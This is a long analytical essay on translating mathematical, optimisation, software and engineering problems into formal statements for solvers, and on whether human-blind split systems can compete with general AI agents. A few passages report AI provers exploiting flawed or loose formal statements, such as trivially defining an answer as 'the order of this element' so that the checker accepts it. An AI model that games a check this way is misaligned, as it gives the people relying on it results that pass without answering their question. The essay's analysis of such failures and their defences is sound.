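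A refutation can also expose a mistake in the request. In *LEAN-GAP*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) translated exercises from a graduate algebra textbook into Lean. One exercise asks for a proof that, for an odd prime p and a positive whole number n, (1 + p)^(p^(n−2)) does not leave a remainder of 1 when divided by p^n. Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, found a counterexample to the Lean version with n = 1 and p = 3. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean evaluates 1 − 2 as 0, and the expression becomes 4, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. The translation had followed the book closely, but the book should have required n to be at least 2.

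The method depends on the assumption that people ask for proofs of true statements. That is reasonable for textbook exercises but not for open questions, where the person may have wanted a refutation.

### Comparing several translations

Another method collects several independent translations and uses the solver to test which imply each other. It then groups equivalent translations and picks one from the largest group.

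Suppose three of five translations of the sequence problem are faithful, one is circular and one is shifted. The shifted version is false, so it can't follow from the faithful ones, and it ends up in a group by itself. With the circular version, extra solving power is a disadvantage. An unrestricted solver, which can prove any two theorems equivalent, would group it with the three faithful statements, and the system might then choose it. A limited search would keep it separate, because deriving the faithful statement from the circular one requires proving the circular version's extra hypothesis, which is the whole problem.

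The vote also fails if the translator makes the same mistake most of the time. A translator that habitually counts from 0 could produce three shifted versions and two faithful ones, and the shifted version would win. In *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking* (2024), Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues found that equivalence voting did no better than rules that need less computation, such as choosing the statement whose text most resembles the others.

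### What repeated attempts can achieve

If each attempt is faithful with probability p, independently of the others, then n attempts include at least one faithful statement with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each translation attempt has a probability p = 0.3 of being faithful, ten attempts include a faithful one 97% of the time, but the system still has to recognise it. Suppose 95% of faithful statements and 10% of unfaithful ones pass its tests. Out of 1,000 attempts, 285 of the 300 faithful statements and 70 of the 700 unfaithful ones pass. A statement that passes therefore has a 285/355, or 80%, chance of being faithful, and making more attempts doesn't change that. Cutting the false-pass rate from 10% to 2% raises this chance to 95%. For a harder request, with p = 0.05, the same cut raises it from 33% to 71%.

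A stronger solver lowers the false-pass rate only for errors it can detect. If half of the 700 unfaithful statements are false and half are true, a perfect solver that relied on refutation alone would discard the 350 false ones and leave 650 statements, 46% of them faithful.

Repeated translation attempts are not independent. Poiroux and colleagues let a small model make up to 1,000 attempts at translating each textbook exercise. A single attempt was right 4.1% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 4.1% chance of being right, 100 attempts would produce at least one faithful statement for 98% of exercises. The measured share after 1,000 attempts was 40.5%. Part of the gap arises because their automatic test misses about half of all correct translations, but a model that misunderstands an exercise also tends to misunderstand it on every attempt. They concluded that picking out the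 correct statement was the main bottleneck. With GPT-4o, 50 attempts and a simple selection rule raised accuracy from 31.0% to 45.1%.

*LEAN-GAP* shows that feedback from a formal tool may do little to make translations more faithful. GPT-5 made one attempt at each of the textbook's 1,966 exercises and produced some compiling Lean for 44% of them. Codex, an agent using the same model, saw Lean's error messages and retried until its code compiled or it ran out of attempts. It reached 95%. A language model judged 45% of GPT-5's files and 51% of Codex's to be faithful. The share it judged to be empty of content rose from 2.2% to 4.6%.

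### Asking the person about consequences

The solver can also derive simple consequences of a statement and let the person who asked confirm or reject them. The shifted version implies that a₂ is 1/2 more than a₁. The person can put n = 2 into the original equation, get a difference of 1, and reject the translation. For the circular version, the solver can report that the conclusion follows from the first hypothesis alone, and the person will recognise that hypothesis as what was to be proved.

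Asking the person questions catches both errors without requiring them to read Lean. The answers also add information that the other methods lack, because they depend on what the person meant. A solver with no information about people can't predict which consequences they would find surprising, but it can look for a case where two candidate translations disagree and ask about it. Three well-chosen yes-or-no questions can single out one of eight candidates. A stronger solver helps by finding simpler cases to ask about, but at least one candidate still has to match what the person meant.

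Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, automated a version of this for the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a catalogue of whole-number sequences and conjectures about them. A language model translated 492 conjectures into Lean. Before attempting a conjecture, the solver had to prove that the Lean definition produced the first few numbers in the encyclopedia's entry, so the listed numbers replaced the person's answers. The solver then proved 44 conjectures. According to *OEIS Open* (2026), people reviewed all 44 and found no mistranslations. However, most requests don't come with such a list, and the conjecture can still be mistranslated when the sequence is defined correctly.

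### Rewarding statements that the solver can prove

Developers can also use the solver's results to train the translator. *Mathesis* did this with statements that had already passed the compiler and a language model's comparison with the original. Training made the translator more likely to write statements like those the prover proved and less likely to write ones like those it failed to prove.

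Training discourages the shifted version because it can't be proved. It encourages the circular version, which is the easiest to prove, unless the language model rejects that version first. With a weak prover, the method can favour the circular version over a faithful one that is too hard for the prover. A stronger prover removes this disadvantage, but because it proves both versions, its results can't distinguish them.

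| Method | Circular version | Shifted version |
|---|---|---|
| Proving the negation | Missed | Caught |
| Equivalence voting, unrestricted solver | Grouped with faithful statements | Caught if it is in the minority |
| Equivalence voting, restricted search | Caught if it is in the minority | Caught if it is in the minority |
| Consequences shown to a person | Caught | Caught |
| Training on the prover's results | Encouraged | Discouraged |

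### What logic cannot decide

Suppose two people use the same words to mean different things, and both meanings make sense. The translator writes the same candidates for both people, so a solver that sees only those candidates can't distinguish the two requests. If it settles on one statement, at least one person gets an answer to the wrong question. A stronger solver can show that the candidates differ, but it can't choose the right one without information about what the person meant.

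Tsoukalas and colleagues gave their AI a problem from a well-known list by the mathematician Ben Green. The problem is whether two collections of functions are the same. The AI solved it for functions whose values are real numbers, but Green told the team he had meant complex numbers. The AI couldn't immediately prove that version. Numerical calculations then suggested a counterexample, and once the team had stated it in Lean, the AI proved that it worked. The solver was strong enough for both versions, but the team needed Green to tell them which one he meant.

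Many errors are easier to settle because the original text is clear. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, maintained by Google DeepMind, and classifies 291 mistranslations that contributors have fixed. In 252 of these (87%), the source was accurate and explicit, so a better translator could have avoided the error without asking anyone. In another 23, the source left out a convention that experts take for granted, and in the remaining 16 the source was wrong. To avoid errors of these two kinds, a translator needs specialist knowledge and sometimes has to ask the person who posed the problem.

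### Misstated open problems that AI solved

The best-known case is problem 124 in Thomas Bloom's online catalogue of more than 1,200 questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem concerns writing whole numbers as sums of distinct powers of given bases. In late November 2025, the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave Aristotle a Lean version from *Formal Conjectures*, and Aristotle produced a checked proof within hours.

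Nguyễn (2025) posted the result on the Lean community's forum in a thread called *Erdos 124 AI Solution*. Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the problem should confirm the statement before anyone got excited, and that he suspected a fault in the Lean version. The Lean version did contain an unintended extra hypothesis, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it.

The larger discrepancy was in Erdős's own writing. Bloom explained in the thread that Erdős had posed a harder version in a 1996 paper with three co-authors and an easier one in two 1997 problem collections. Aristotle had solved the easier one. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, so the problem followed from a known result called Brown's criterion. Nobody had noticed this until Alexeev ran Aristotle. Bloom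 thought few people had seriously tried the problem, and said he had added it to his site and moved on.

Similar cases followed. The mathematician John Baez reports that Aristotle's proof of problem 480 was trivial and relied on an error in the Lean statement. Problem 728 asks for whole numbers a, b and n such that a! · b! divides n! · (a + b − n)!, with a + b larger than n by a certain margin (n! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n). The posted question had an easy answer, because the two products are identical when a and b both equal n. It also needed an upper limit on a + b. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that an AI proof settled one reading of the vague question, and that participants in the site's forum then identified the intended reading.

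A single symbol caused the trouble in a draft of problem 918, which concerns the number of colours needed for infinite networks. A 1968 paper by Erdős and András Hajnal uses "at most" where a 1969 paper by Erdős has an exact value. Google DeepMind's prover AlphaProof found a trivial solution to the exact version, which helped reveal the ambiguity.

The solver exposed these errors by producing suspiciously easy proofs, but people who knew the problems had to recognise what had gone wrong.

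### Whether solvers expose bad statements or exploit them

Google DeepMind's provers regularly try to prove or refute the statements in *Formal Conjectures*, and people who inspect the results mostly find mistranslations. *OEIS Open* suggests this is because misstated conjectures are probably easier to resolve than correct ones.

This effect should weaken as solvers improve. Suppose 50 of 1,000 open problems are misstated, and a solver resolves half of the misstated problems and 1% of the others. It would resolve about 35 problems, and 25 of them would be misstated, so a reviewer would have good reason to check each one closely. Now suppose a stronger solver resolves 90% of the misstated problems and 30% of the others. It would resolve 330 problems, of which 45, or 14%, would be misstated. Reviewers could find more errors, but they would have to read almost ten times as many statements, and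 an easy proof would be weaker evidence that a problem was misstated.

An audit of 100 statements from *Formal Conjectures*, none of them open problems, roughly indicates how many unfaithful statements a solver could catch without people. It found at least 14, even though experts had reviewed the collection. Four were unprovable, three were weaker than intended, and seven had a slightly different meaning but were at least as hard as the original. If a perfect solver refuted all four unprovable statements, the faithful share of the remainder would rise only from 86% to about 90%, because the solver could prove the other ten as written. AlphaProof proved between 43% and 49% of the 100 statements and refuted none.

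The mix of errors could differ for a poor translator, which may write more false statements than people do. But in *FormalMATH*, refutation also caught far fewer errors than the human experts did afterwards.

Solvers can also exploit error-free statements. One exercise in *LEAN-GAP* asks for the order of each element of a group, which is a specific number. In Lean, the solver fills in the answers and proves them correct, so it could define each answer as "the order of this element" and prove it in one step. The proof checker would accept this, so someone had to anticipate the trick. Lee and colleagues wrote a program that rejects answers that aren't in the expected form.

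On this evidence, solvers working alone would exploit more bad statements than they expose. That ratio improves when a knowledgeable person checks each result, which is normal for famous open problems but rare for everyday requests. Even for open problems, people with the right knowledge can be hard to find. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* introduces a benchmark of 68 problems. Epoch AI used AI to translate 18 of them into Lean. The translations passed an initial review, but Epoch AI warns that its staff are not Lean experts and that errors may remain.

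## How the limit differs in optimisation, software and engineering

Mathematicians ask unusually exact questions. Most economic value comes from fields such as transport, energy and software, where the person with the problem rarely has a precise statement of it to translate. The amount of translation a task needs varies widely between these fields, and even within a single field. Mathematical optimisation has the longest record, where people have been writing formal problems for machines to solve for decades.

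### Optimisation solvers and their modellers

An optimisation solver takes a list of quantities to choose, a formula to minimise or maximise, and a set of constraints, and returns the best choice that meets the constraints. In a linear program, the formula and the constraints only add up quantities multiplied by fixed numbers. A mixed-integer program also requires some quantities to be whole numbers, such as the number of lorries a haulier sends. Specialists called modellers do the translator's job by turning a company's problem into formulas.

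In one respect, these solvers test the split design better than today's provers, most of which are language models. The solvers are conventional algorithms, so the only information they have about people is what the modeller writes down.

Optimisation solvers have also become much faster. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, summarise earlier studies by Robert Bixby's group, which found that linear programming became about a million times faster between 1987 and 2001. Better machines and better algorithms each contributed a factor of about a thousand. Koch and colleagues measured the progress over the next two decades themselves. They found that computers became about 20 times faster and that better algorithms added a factor of about 9 for linear programs and 50 for mixed-integer ones, giving total speed-ups of about 180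 and 1,000. Mittelmann, in *Benchmarking Optimization Software*, puts the whole historical speed-up for mixed-integer problems at a trillion.

Gurobi (2017), which sells a leading solver, describes a production-planning model with 401,640 constraints. The company's figures imply that an early solver would have needed about a month to solve it. A 1997 solver took an hour and a half, and a 2003 solver took 59 seconds.

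Most of the benefit came from hard problems becoming solvable. In one of the studies that Koch and colleagues summarise, a 1991 solver finished 15% of 1,852 mixed-integer problems within about eight hours each, and the 2007 version finished 67% on the same hardware. Problems that were already easy gained much less.

Modellers responded by writing bigger problems, as Gustafson's scientists did when they got faster computers. The largest linear program that Bixby's group could handle in 1999 had about 1.7 million variables. A more recent collection of practical models includes one with more than 200 million variables, which takes about an hour and a half to solve.

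A model can grow this much because its size depends mostly on the data. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an abstract model, which uses symbols for its data, from a concrete one, which has the numbers filled in. Its example decides which power plants to run in each hour, using four kinds of constraint: each plant's output limits, total demand, reserve capacity, and a rule that detects when a plant starts up. The same abstract model produces about 7,200 individual constraints for 100 plants over a day and about 504,000 for 1,000 plants over a week.

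The same example shows how small a translation error can be. The problem requires the plants that are running to have enough spare capacity to cope with unexpected demand. As printed, the survey's constraint is

sum over all plants of (maximum output − actual output) ≥ required reserve

Suppose two plants can each produce 100 megawatts, demand is 100 megawatts and the required reserve is 20. The solver can run one plant at full power and leave the other off. The formula then counts 100 megawatts of reserve, all of it from the plant that is off, although the running plant can't produce any more. A good solver will choose this plan because it avoids the cost of starting the second plant. Multiplying each plant's maximum output by 1 if it is on and by 0 if it is off corrects the formula.

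### Did modelling hold the solvers back?

The evidence on this is thin and mostly indirect. Xiao and colleagues cite a survey in which 81% of Gurobi's users held advanced degrees, nearly half of them in operations research, the academic field that studies such problems. In *OptiMind*, a project led by Microsoft Research, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) call writing models a "skill-intensive bottleneck" and say the skill typically takes years of specialised training. Neither source measures how many hospitals and warehouses never used a solver because nobody there could write a model.

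There is better evidence that solver speed stopped being the main obstacle for linear programs. According to Gurobi, by 2017 practitioners considered linear programming a solved problem, and slow linear programming was holding up only about 2% of mixed-integer problems. A faster solver would therefore have helped little with an ordinary linear model, whoever wrote it.

The limit also depends on how often a model is reused. If a modeller spends 30 days on a model that a company solves once, cutting the solution time from a month to a minute only halves the total time. But a company that replans every day could not use the model at all if it took a month to solve. On the available evidence, the need for human modellers probably limited how many organisations used solvers, but had much less effect on how much each gained from a faster solver.

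### Language models that write optimisation models

Language models could remove some of that limit. *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, a survey from June 2026, lists the best reported scores on the main benchmarks. Most of these scores come from small specialised models of 2024 and 2025. The right-hand column gives the minimum share of problems in the same benchmarks that 11 experts working with Xiao and colleagues found to be faulty. Some of these had the wrong answer in the key, and others were ambiguous or impossible to solve.

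| Benchmark | Best reported score (%) | Faulty problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| NL4Opt (simple linear programs) | 97.3 | 26.4 |
| MAMO-Easy | 96 | 8.1 |
| NLP4LP | 89 | 21.7 |
| MAMO-Complex | 85.8 | 23.7 |
| IndustryOR (industrial cases) | 57 | 54.0 |
| RetailOpt-190 (many interacting constraints) | 31.1 | Checked by hand |

The first row looks odd because, if both figures describe the same 289 problems, the best system matched the answer key on nearly all the faulty ones too. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) therefore treats the scores as optimistic upper bounds.

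Errors in the harder benchmarks, however, seem to have made translators look worse than they were, because a correct optimisation model is marked wrong when the benchmark's own answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues had optimisation experts review three of these test sets four times over a month. About half of the problems in IndustryOR and MAMO-Complex, and 41% of those in OptMATH, needed correction or clarification. The same small language model, used in the same way, scored 40% to 60% on the original problems and 70% to 90% on the corrected ones.

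After further training, and with hints and five attempts at each problem, the small model reached 78.5% on the corrected IndustryOR and above 90% on the other two. GPT-5, a general model from 2025, scored about 83% on IndustryOR without hints. Translating complete descriptions of ordinary planning problems is therefore no longer a severe obstacle. Results on the hand-checked RetailOpt-190 suggest that translating problems with many interacting constraints may still be one, at least for the systems in the table.

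Many of the remaining errors are systematic. In one problem, regions with spare medicine ship it to regions that are short of it. The untrained model ruled out shipments to regions that already had enough, treating them as unnecessary. But if sending a crate from A to C costs $10 directly and $5 through B, the cheapest plan may send A's crates through B even though B needs none. Zhang and colleagues collected about 200 short hints about mistakes like this, sorted by type of problem. The hints improved most of the models the team tested, including models from other developers, so part of a translator's skill can be reused across models.

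The solver's output can also expose mistakes. In one case, the proposed plan stored more goods than the warehouse could hold. The language model detected the problem, found an inequality pointing the wrong way and reversed it. Such errors are easier to spot in a plan than in a proof because the plan describes familiar things, such as lorries and warehouses. Without any hints, an earlier trained version of the model scored 73% on OptMATH with one attempt and 82% with five.

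These scores depend on comparing one number, such as the total cost, with the answer key. *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (2026), a study of how to repair optimisation models, warns that a model can give a correct result without being completely faithful. The flawed reserve constraint, for example, gives the right schedule whenever the running plants have enough spare capacity. Zhang and colleagues examined the models behind 30 of their system's answers that matched the key and found all 30 correct. This is encouraging, but with a sample that small, the true error rate could still be close to 10%.

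The tests also leave out much of a modeller's job, because each description already contains all the data and requirements. In a company, someone first has to find out what those are.

### Generic and purpose-specific properties of software

In software, the amount of translation depends mainly on what someone wants to prove. A generic property, such as "never crashes with a memory error", applies to almost any program. A memory error occurs when a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. Experts can define the property once, in terms of what the processor does, and reuse the definition for every program.

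A purpose-specific property depends on what one program is for. A payment system shouldn't charge a customer twice, for instance, but no library of definitions can supply the rules of a particular shop. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, uses traffic lights to explain TLA+, a language for specifying systems with several parts running at once. One property is that at most one light is green at any time, which holds even at a junction where every light stays red forever. Requiring each light to turn green eventually rules out that design, but still allows drivers to wait for a year. Someone who knows about drivers has to notice that the specification needs a limit on the wait. Wayne also points out that TLA+ cannot express some properties, and a stronger solver wouldn't change that.

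Software that breaks a rule specific to its purpose often shows no visible failure. For example, a payment system may charge twice and still run smoothly. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. These bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

### The proofs for 123 libraries

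An October 2026 project by Anthropic and the company Theorem shows how far a solver can go with generic properties. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, or running software on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. A fuzz test specifies which part of a library to run and how to feed it an input. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says that the team converted existing fuzz tests into specifications automatically. A fuzz test shows only that the inputs tried so far cause no crash, whereas the specification requires that no input of up to 64 megabytes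 causes one. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, too many to test them all.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports 239 entry points, or about two per library. For each, Claude had to prove that the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. The guarantee applies to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. According to OpenNET, the proofs run to about 180 million lines, and Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

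These properties are almost entirely generic. Assertions are a partial exception, since programmers write them to check their expectations about a particular piece of code. Otherwise, the proofs don't show that a library does its job, so a library for reading documents could still pass if it returned a blank page every time.

The project needed little translation because developers had already written the fuzz tests, and one definition of "no crash" covered all the libraries. With the same method, a stronger solver could cover more of OSS-Fuzz with hardly any new translation. The project therefore supports the view that a modest translator is enough, but only for properties like "no crash" that can be defined once for many libraries.

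In the same project, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a data compression format, follows the public standard RFC 1950. This property is specific to the code's purpose. Someone still had to write the standard in formal language, but engineers had decided decades earlier what it required. Internet protocols, file formats and cryptographic methods often have public standards like this, while a company's internal software usually doesn't.

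An existing program can also serve as the specification. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a project that translated material from Rocq, another proof language, into Lean. Each translation had to mean the same as its original, so people could define once how to generate the specification for every task. Theorem reports that this was 350 times as fast as verifying the translations by hand. The same idea could help a company rewrite old software in a safer language, but a faithful copy would keep the original's logic bugs.

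### Specifications for one program

When no standard or older program exists, someone has to write the specification from the program's purpose. In 2025, the benchmarks Verina and CLEVER tested language models separately on writing specifications and on proving that code met them. On Verina, the best models wrote many acceptable specifications but completed very few proofs.

In the newest comparable scores, by contrast, all eight models did better at proving the research theorems in *FormalTCS* than at stating them formally. That benchmark doesn't test ordinary programs, and it scores translations strictly, so it is only indirect evidence about software.

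Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who verify software professionally, describe a similar change in *The proof is in the spec*. They write that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. Their claim calls for some caution because their employer, Runtime Verification, sells help with those tasks.

Tolmach and Klaus discuss an example from Boris Cherny, who leads the coding tool Claude Code at Anthropic. Cherny had Claude Opus 5.5 express part of Anthropic's software in Lean and TLA+. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs. The AI did both the translating and the solving, apparently with little human help. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but say that such a run doesn't establish that the code is correct.

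A poor specification can do more harm when someone wants a guarantee than when an AI is looking for bugs. In a bug search, a wrong property produces a false alarm, which a programmer can dismiss after looking at the code, and a missing property means one more bug goes unfound. But a missing property can make a guarantee worthless without anyone noticing.

Keles (2026) similarly complains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean many different things by "formally verified", and that systems described this way can still have bugs. Keles is still optimistic and expects developers to build software around components they can verify. That would suit a split system, because a small component such as a compression routine is much easier to specify than the whole product.

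### Hardware and new fields

Chip designers may have met the translation limit first. Min, He and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Level Autoformalization*, argue that the bottleneck in hardware verification is formalising specifications, because mature tools already handle most of the proving. This is a position paper, and it does not measure how much time engineers spend on each part. Still, its claim matches what the pessimists would predict for a field where solvers have been strong for years.

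Min and colleagues also stress how much people have to build in a new field before anyone can state a theorem in it. In Euclidean geometry, the first layer defines points and basic relations, such as two points lying on the same side of a line. The next defines angles and triangles, and another adds notation and basic results. The best translation method they cite gets 71.4% of geometry statements right, but people had already written all these layers. Mathlib provides such layers for much of mathematics. In a field without a library, such as most branches of engineering, creating one is the main part of the work. The first users do most of it, because later translators can reuse the definitions of, say, a valve, a pump or a safe pressure.

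### Engineering and public decisions

The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is trying to extend formal methods to physical systems through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme. In the programme's May 2026 thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann expects AI to produce proofs on a far larger scale than today. Ammann writes that as this happens, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people need to understand and audit carefully.

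An engineering problem needs more translation than a mathematical one because the formal statement has to describe part of the physical world. To prove that a controller keeps a power grid stable, engineers need equations for the grid, a definition of stability and assumptions about what can go wrong. The proof applies to the real grid only as far as the equations and assumptions are right.

Suppose a town has two power lines, each with a 1% chance of failing on a given day, and the model treats their failures as independent. In the model, the chance of losing both on the same day is 0.01%, so a solver can prove that the grid meets a limit of 0.05%. If most failures come from storms that bring down both lines together, the real chance is close to 1%, or 20 times the limit. The proof is correct for the model, and a stronger solver would reach the same conclusion faster.

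One research area in Ammann's programme addresses this problem. Its researchers look for ways to help people express goals and requirements, including knowledge they have never put into words or that is spread across several organisations. They also want tools that show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, so that they can judge a specification without reading all the mathematics. Another tool would compare measurements from the running system with the model. In the example, it could raise an alarm after the first storm that took down both lines.

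A lot of work can come before any solving. *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's web page for the programme, describes a team that wants to make the supply of medicines more reliable. The team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, then built a library of mathematical models of the processes involved. Other companies could reuse much of that library, though each would still have to add its own contracts, stocks and priorities.

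Public decisions are also difficult because people want different things. A specification may have to state how much risk is acceptable, and Ammann asks how such choices can be legitimate to the people they affect. A further research area therefore covers ways for groups to deliberate about risk and mathematical methods for combining their preferences. Even a translator that captured each person's wishes perfectly would not be enough, because those wishes would conflict.

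A strong solver can make the choice easier, but people still have to make it. Suppose a town is planning flood defences. Residents probably can't give good answers if asked in advance how many pounds they would pay to avoid one flood. The solver could instead find the cheapest design for each level of risk, perhaps £20 million for one flood in 100 years, £30 million for one in 200 and £90 million for one in 1,000. Residents can discuss these three options more easily than an abstract exchange rate between money and safety. But the solver compares designs only on the measures someone has specified, here floods and pounds, so residents have to notice if the cheapest wall blocks the only path to the beach.

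ARIA has meanwhile narrowed the programme's practical work to focus mainly on cybersecurity. It cancelled a machine-learning track and later dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cybersecurity, and does not mention any difficulty in writing specifications. But the change moves the programme toward a field with more generic properties and published standards.

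The table ranks types of task by how much translation they need, from least to most. The order is a judgement, because translation effort has no common scale. Near the top, a better solver can take on many more tasks that already have formal statements. Near the bottom, it mainly solves the same specified problem faster or more exactly, and most further improvement has to come from a better specification.

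| Task | What already exists | What someone still has to translate |
|---|---|---|
| Prove that a program never crashes with a memory error | A definition that works for almost all programs | Which parts to run, and on what machine |
| Prove that new code behaves like old code | The old code | What counts as the same behaviour, once for many tasks |
| Solve an established planning model again | The model | New data, and any change in the rules |
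| Prove that a program follows a published standard | A detailed document | The document, once |
| Plan from a complete written description | All the data and requirements, in words | The whole model, though language models often get it right |
| Prove that a custom program or chip does its job | Partial documents and the developers' knowledge | The purpose, including rules that nobody wrote down |
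| Control or plan a physical operation | Scattered expertise and incomplete data | A model of the operation, its goals and its risks |
| Make a public decision | Conflicting wishes | What to measure, how much risk to accept and whose wishes count for how much |

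## Whether a split system can compete with general agents

A general agent can use everything it knows about people while it solves a problem, an ability that the developer of a split system deliberately gives up. Whether anyone will use the split system depends on how much this restriction hurts its performance and what users get in return.

### Training and performance competitiveness

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) divides competitiveness into two parts. A system has *training competitiveness* if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could train it without losing that lead. It has *performance competitiveness* if, once finished, it would do the jobs people want advanced AI for. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) keeps the distinction but calls the first part *implementation competitiveness*.

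"STEM AI" is the proposal on Hubinger's list that comes closest to a human-blind solver. Its developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal workings, to make sure its reasoning stays within those subjects. Hubinger refers readers to Kumar and Garrabrant for the reasons to avoid modeling humans.

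Hubinger leaves open whether STEM AI would be competitive to train. That depends on how hard scientific problems are for machine learning compared with language or robotics, and in 2020 nobody knew how far the early progress in theorem proving and protein folding would go. Hubinger calls performance "one of the biggest sticking points", because a system that does only science and mathematics can't do most of what people want from advanced AI. But Hubinger also says that solving many purely scientific problems, such as protein folding, could bring economic gains that easily surpass those from any other form of advanced AI. Someone who wants advanced AI mainly to cure diseases might find STEM AI an acceptable substitute.

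He is more worried about safety research. Developers could use every other system on the list to help make the next generation of AI safe, but not STEM AI, because its safety depends on never modeling people. It might produce technology that makes advanced AI easier to build without making it safer. A split system could at least prove theorems for safety researchers, though Bob complains in the Arbital dialogue that they seldom have a theorem ready to prove.

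### Giving up performance when rivals don't

In his reply to Kumar and Garrabrant, Shah thought developers could probably build AI without human models, but that this strategy would work only if nobody built the most useful kinds of AI before someone had solved the problems with human models. Otherwise the restricted systems would lose to unrestricted ones, and the danger would remain.

Shah saw two ways to meet this condition. One is strong global coordination, on which he had no firm view. The other is for a single developer to suddenly leap ahead of everyone else and use its AI to prevent others from building dangerous systems. A human-blind AI is badly suited to this because it can't consider how society would respond to its actions. People would have to devise the plan themselves, and the AI could contribute only a narrow "superpower", such as a new technology. He thought this would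 be particularly hard, though he admitted he was relying on intuition.

Competition from general agents is a stronger objection to a split system as a plan to protect the world than as a product. A haulier buying a route planner doesn't need it to do everything else a chatbot can do. A split system could therefore sell well to hauliers and chip designers while other companies went on building agents with detailed models of humans. In that case, it would do little about the risk that led Kumar and Garrabrant to propose human-blind AI.

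### The Mathematical Olympiad from 2024 to 2026

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives the most direct comparison between split systems and general agents, since both have attempted it. The annual contest has six problems for school students, each worth seven points, over two 4.5-hour sessions.

In 2024 Google DeepMind used a split system on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts translated the problems into formal language, then AlphaGeometry 2 worked on the geometry problem and AlphaProof on the rest. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. They solved one problem within minutes, needed up to three days for the other three, and never solved the two on combinatorics. Because experts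 did the translation, the score was limited by the solvers rather than by a weak translator.

A mediocre translator can help to train a strong solver. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes how AlphaProof learned by trying to prove or refute millions of Lean statements. A version of Google's general model Gemini had translated these from about a million problems in ordinary language. Translation mistakes matter much less in training than in answering a request, because a solver can practise on a mistranslated problem as long as it is neither trivial nor hopeless.

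A year later, Google DeepMind reached gold without using a formal language. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that a general Gemini model read the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in English. It solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limit, scoring 35 points.

Some companies still entered formal systems in 2025. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, the mathematician Emily Riehl writes that Harmonic posted Lean proofs of five problems and that ByteDance solved four, a silver-level result. *Formal Conjectures*, however, credits ByteDance's prover with gold as well. The best formal system solved as many problems as Gemini, but people had to rewrite the questions for the formal systems, and the systems still took days.

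The jump from silver to gold is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that an Olympiad usually has two hard problems, but the 2025 one had only one, which was extremely hard. Five correct solutions therefore showed only that a system could solve easy or medium problems. Riehl adds that AI models often write several solutions and submit the best, which students can't do, and that the organisers could not check how much computing power the companies used.

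By July 2026 the contest was too easy to separate the two designs. GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* reports that official graders gave full marks to models from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu, a score only seven of the 666 human contestants matched. Deedy Das, an investor, also tested systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot on the problems and said that all four scored the full 42 points. On the formal side, *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) presents EasyProver, an agent that proved Lean versions of all six problems. EasyProver also settled, by proof or refutation, all 189 tasks in the software benchmark Verina, on which the best models of 2025 completed very few proofs.

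Formal systems had therefore caught up on contest problems, but with the help of general models. EasyProver is an off-the-shelf general model with Lean tools and no additional training.

### The £18 million that ARIA didn't spend

Funders of specialised AI have faced the same competition. In a June 2025 call for proposals, ARIA offered £18 million to a single non-profit to develop the machine learning for its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA planned to keep powerful AI inside a secure facility and use it to produce narrower tools with mathematical guarantees of safety. The work would have run from early 2026 to the end of 2027.

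ARIA cancelled the award before choosing a winner. David Dalrymple, who directed the programme, explains the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Each of the last four or five leading general models had been more capable than he expected. A dedicated team now seemed much less valuable to him because he thought many of the abilities it would have developed would soon arrive "by default". He already thought ARIA would probably reject every applicant.

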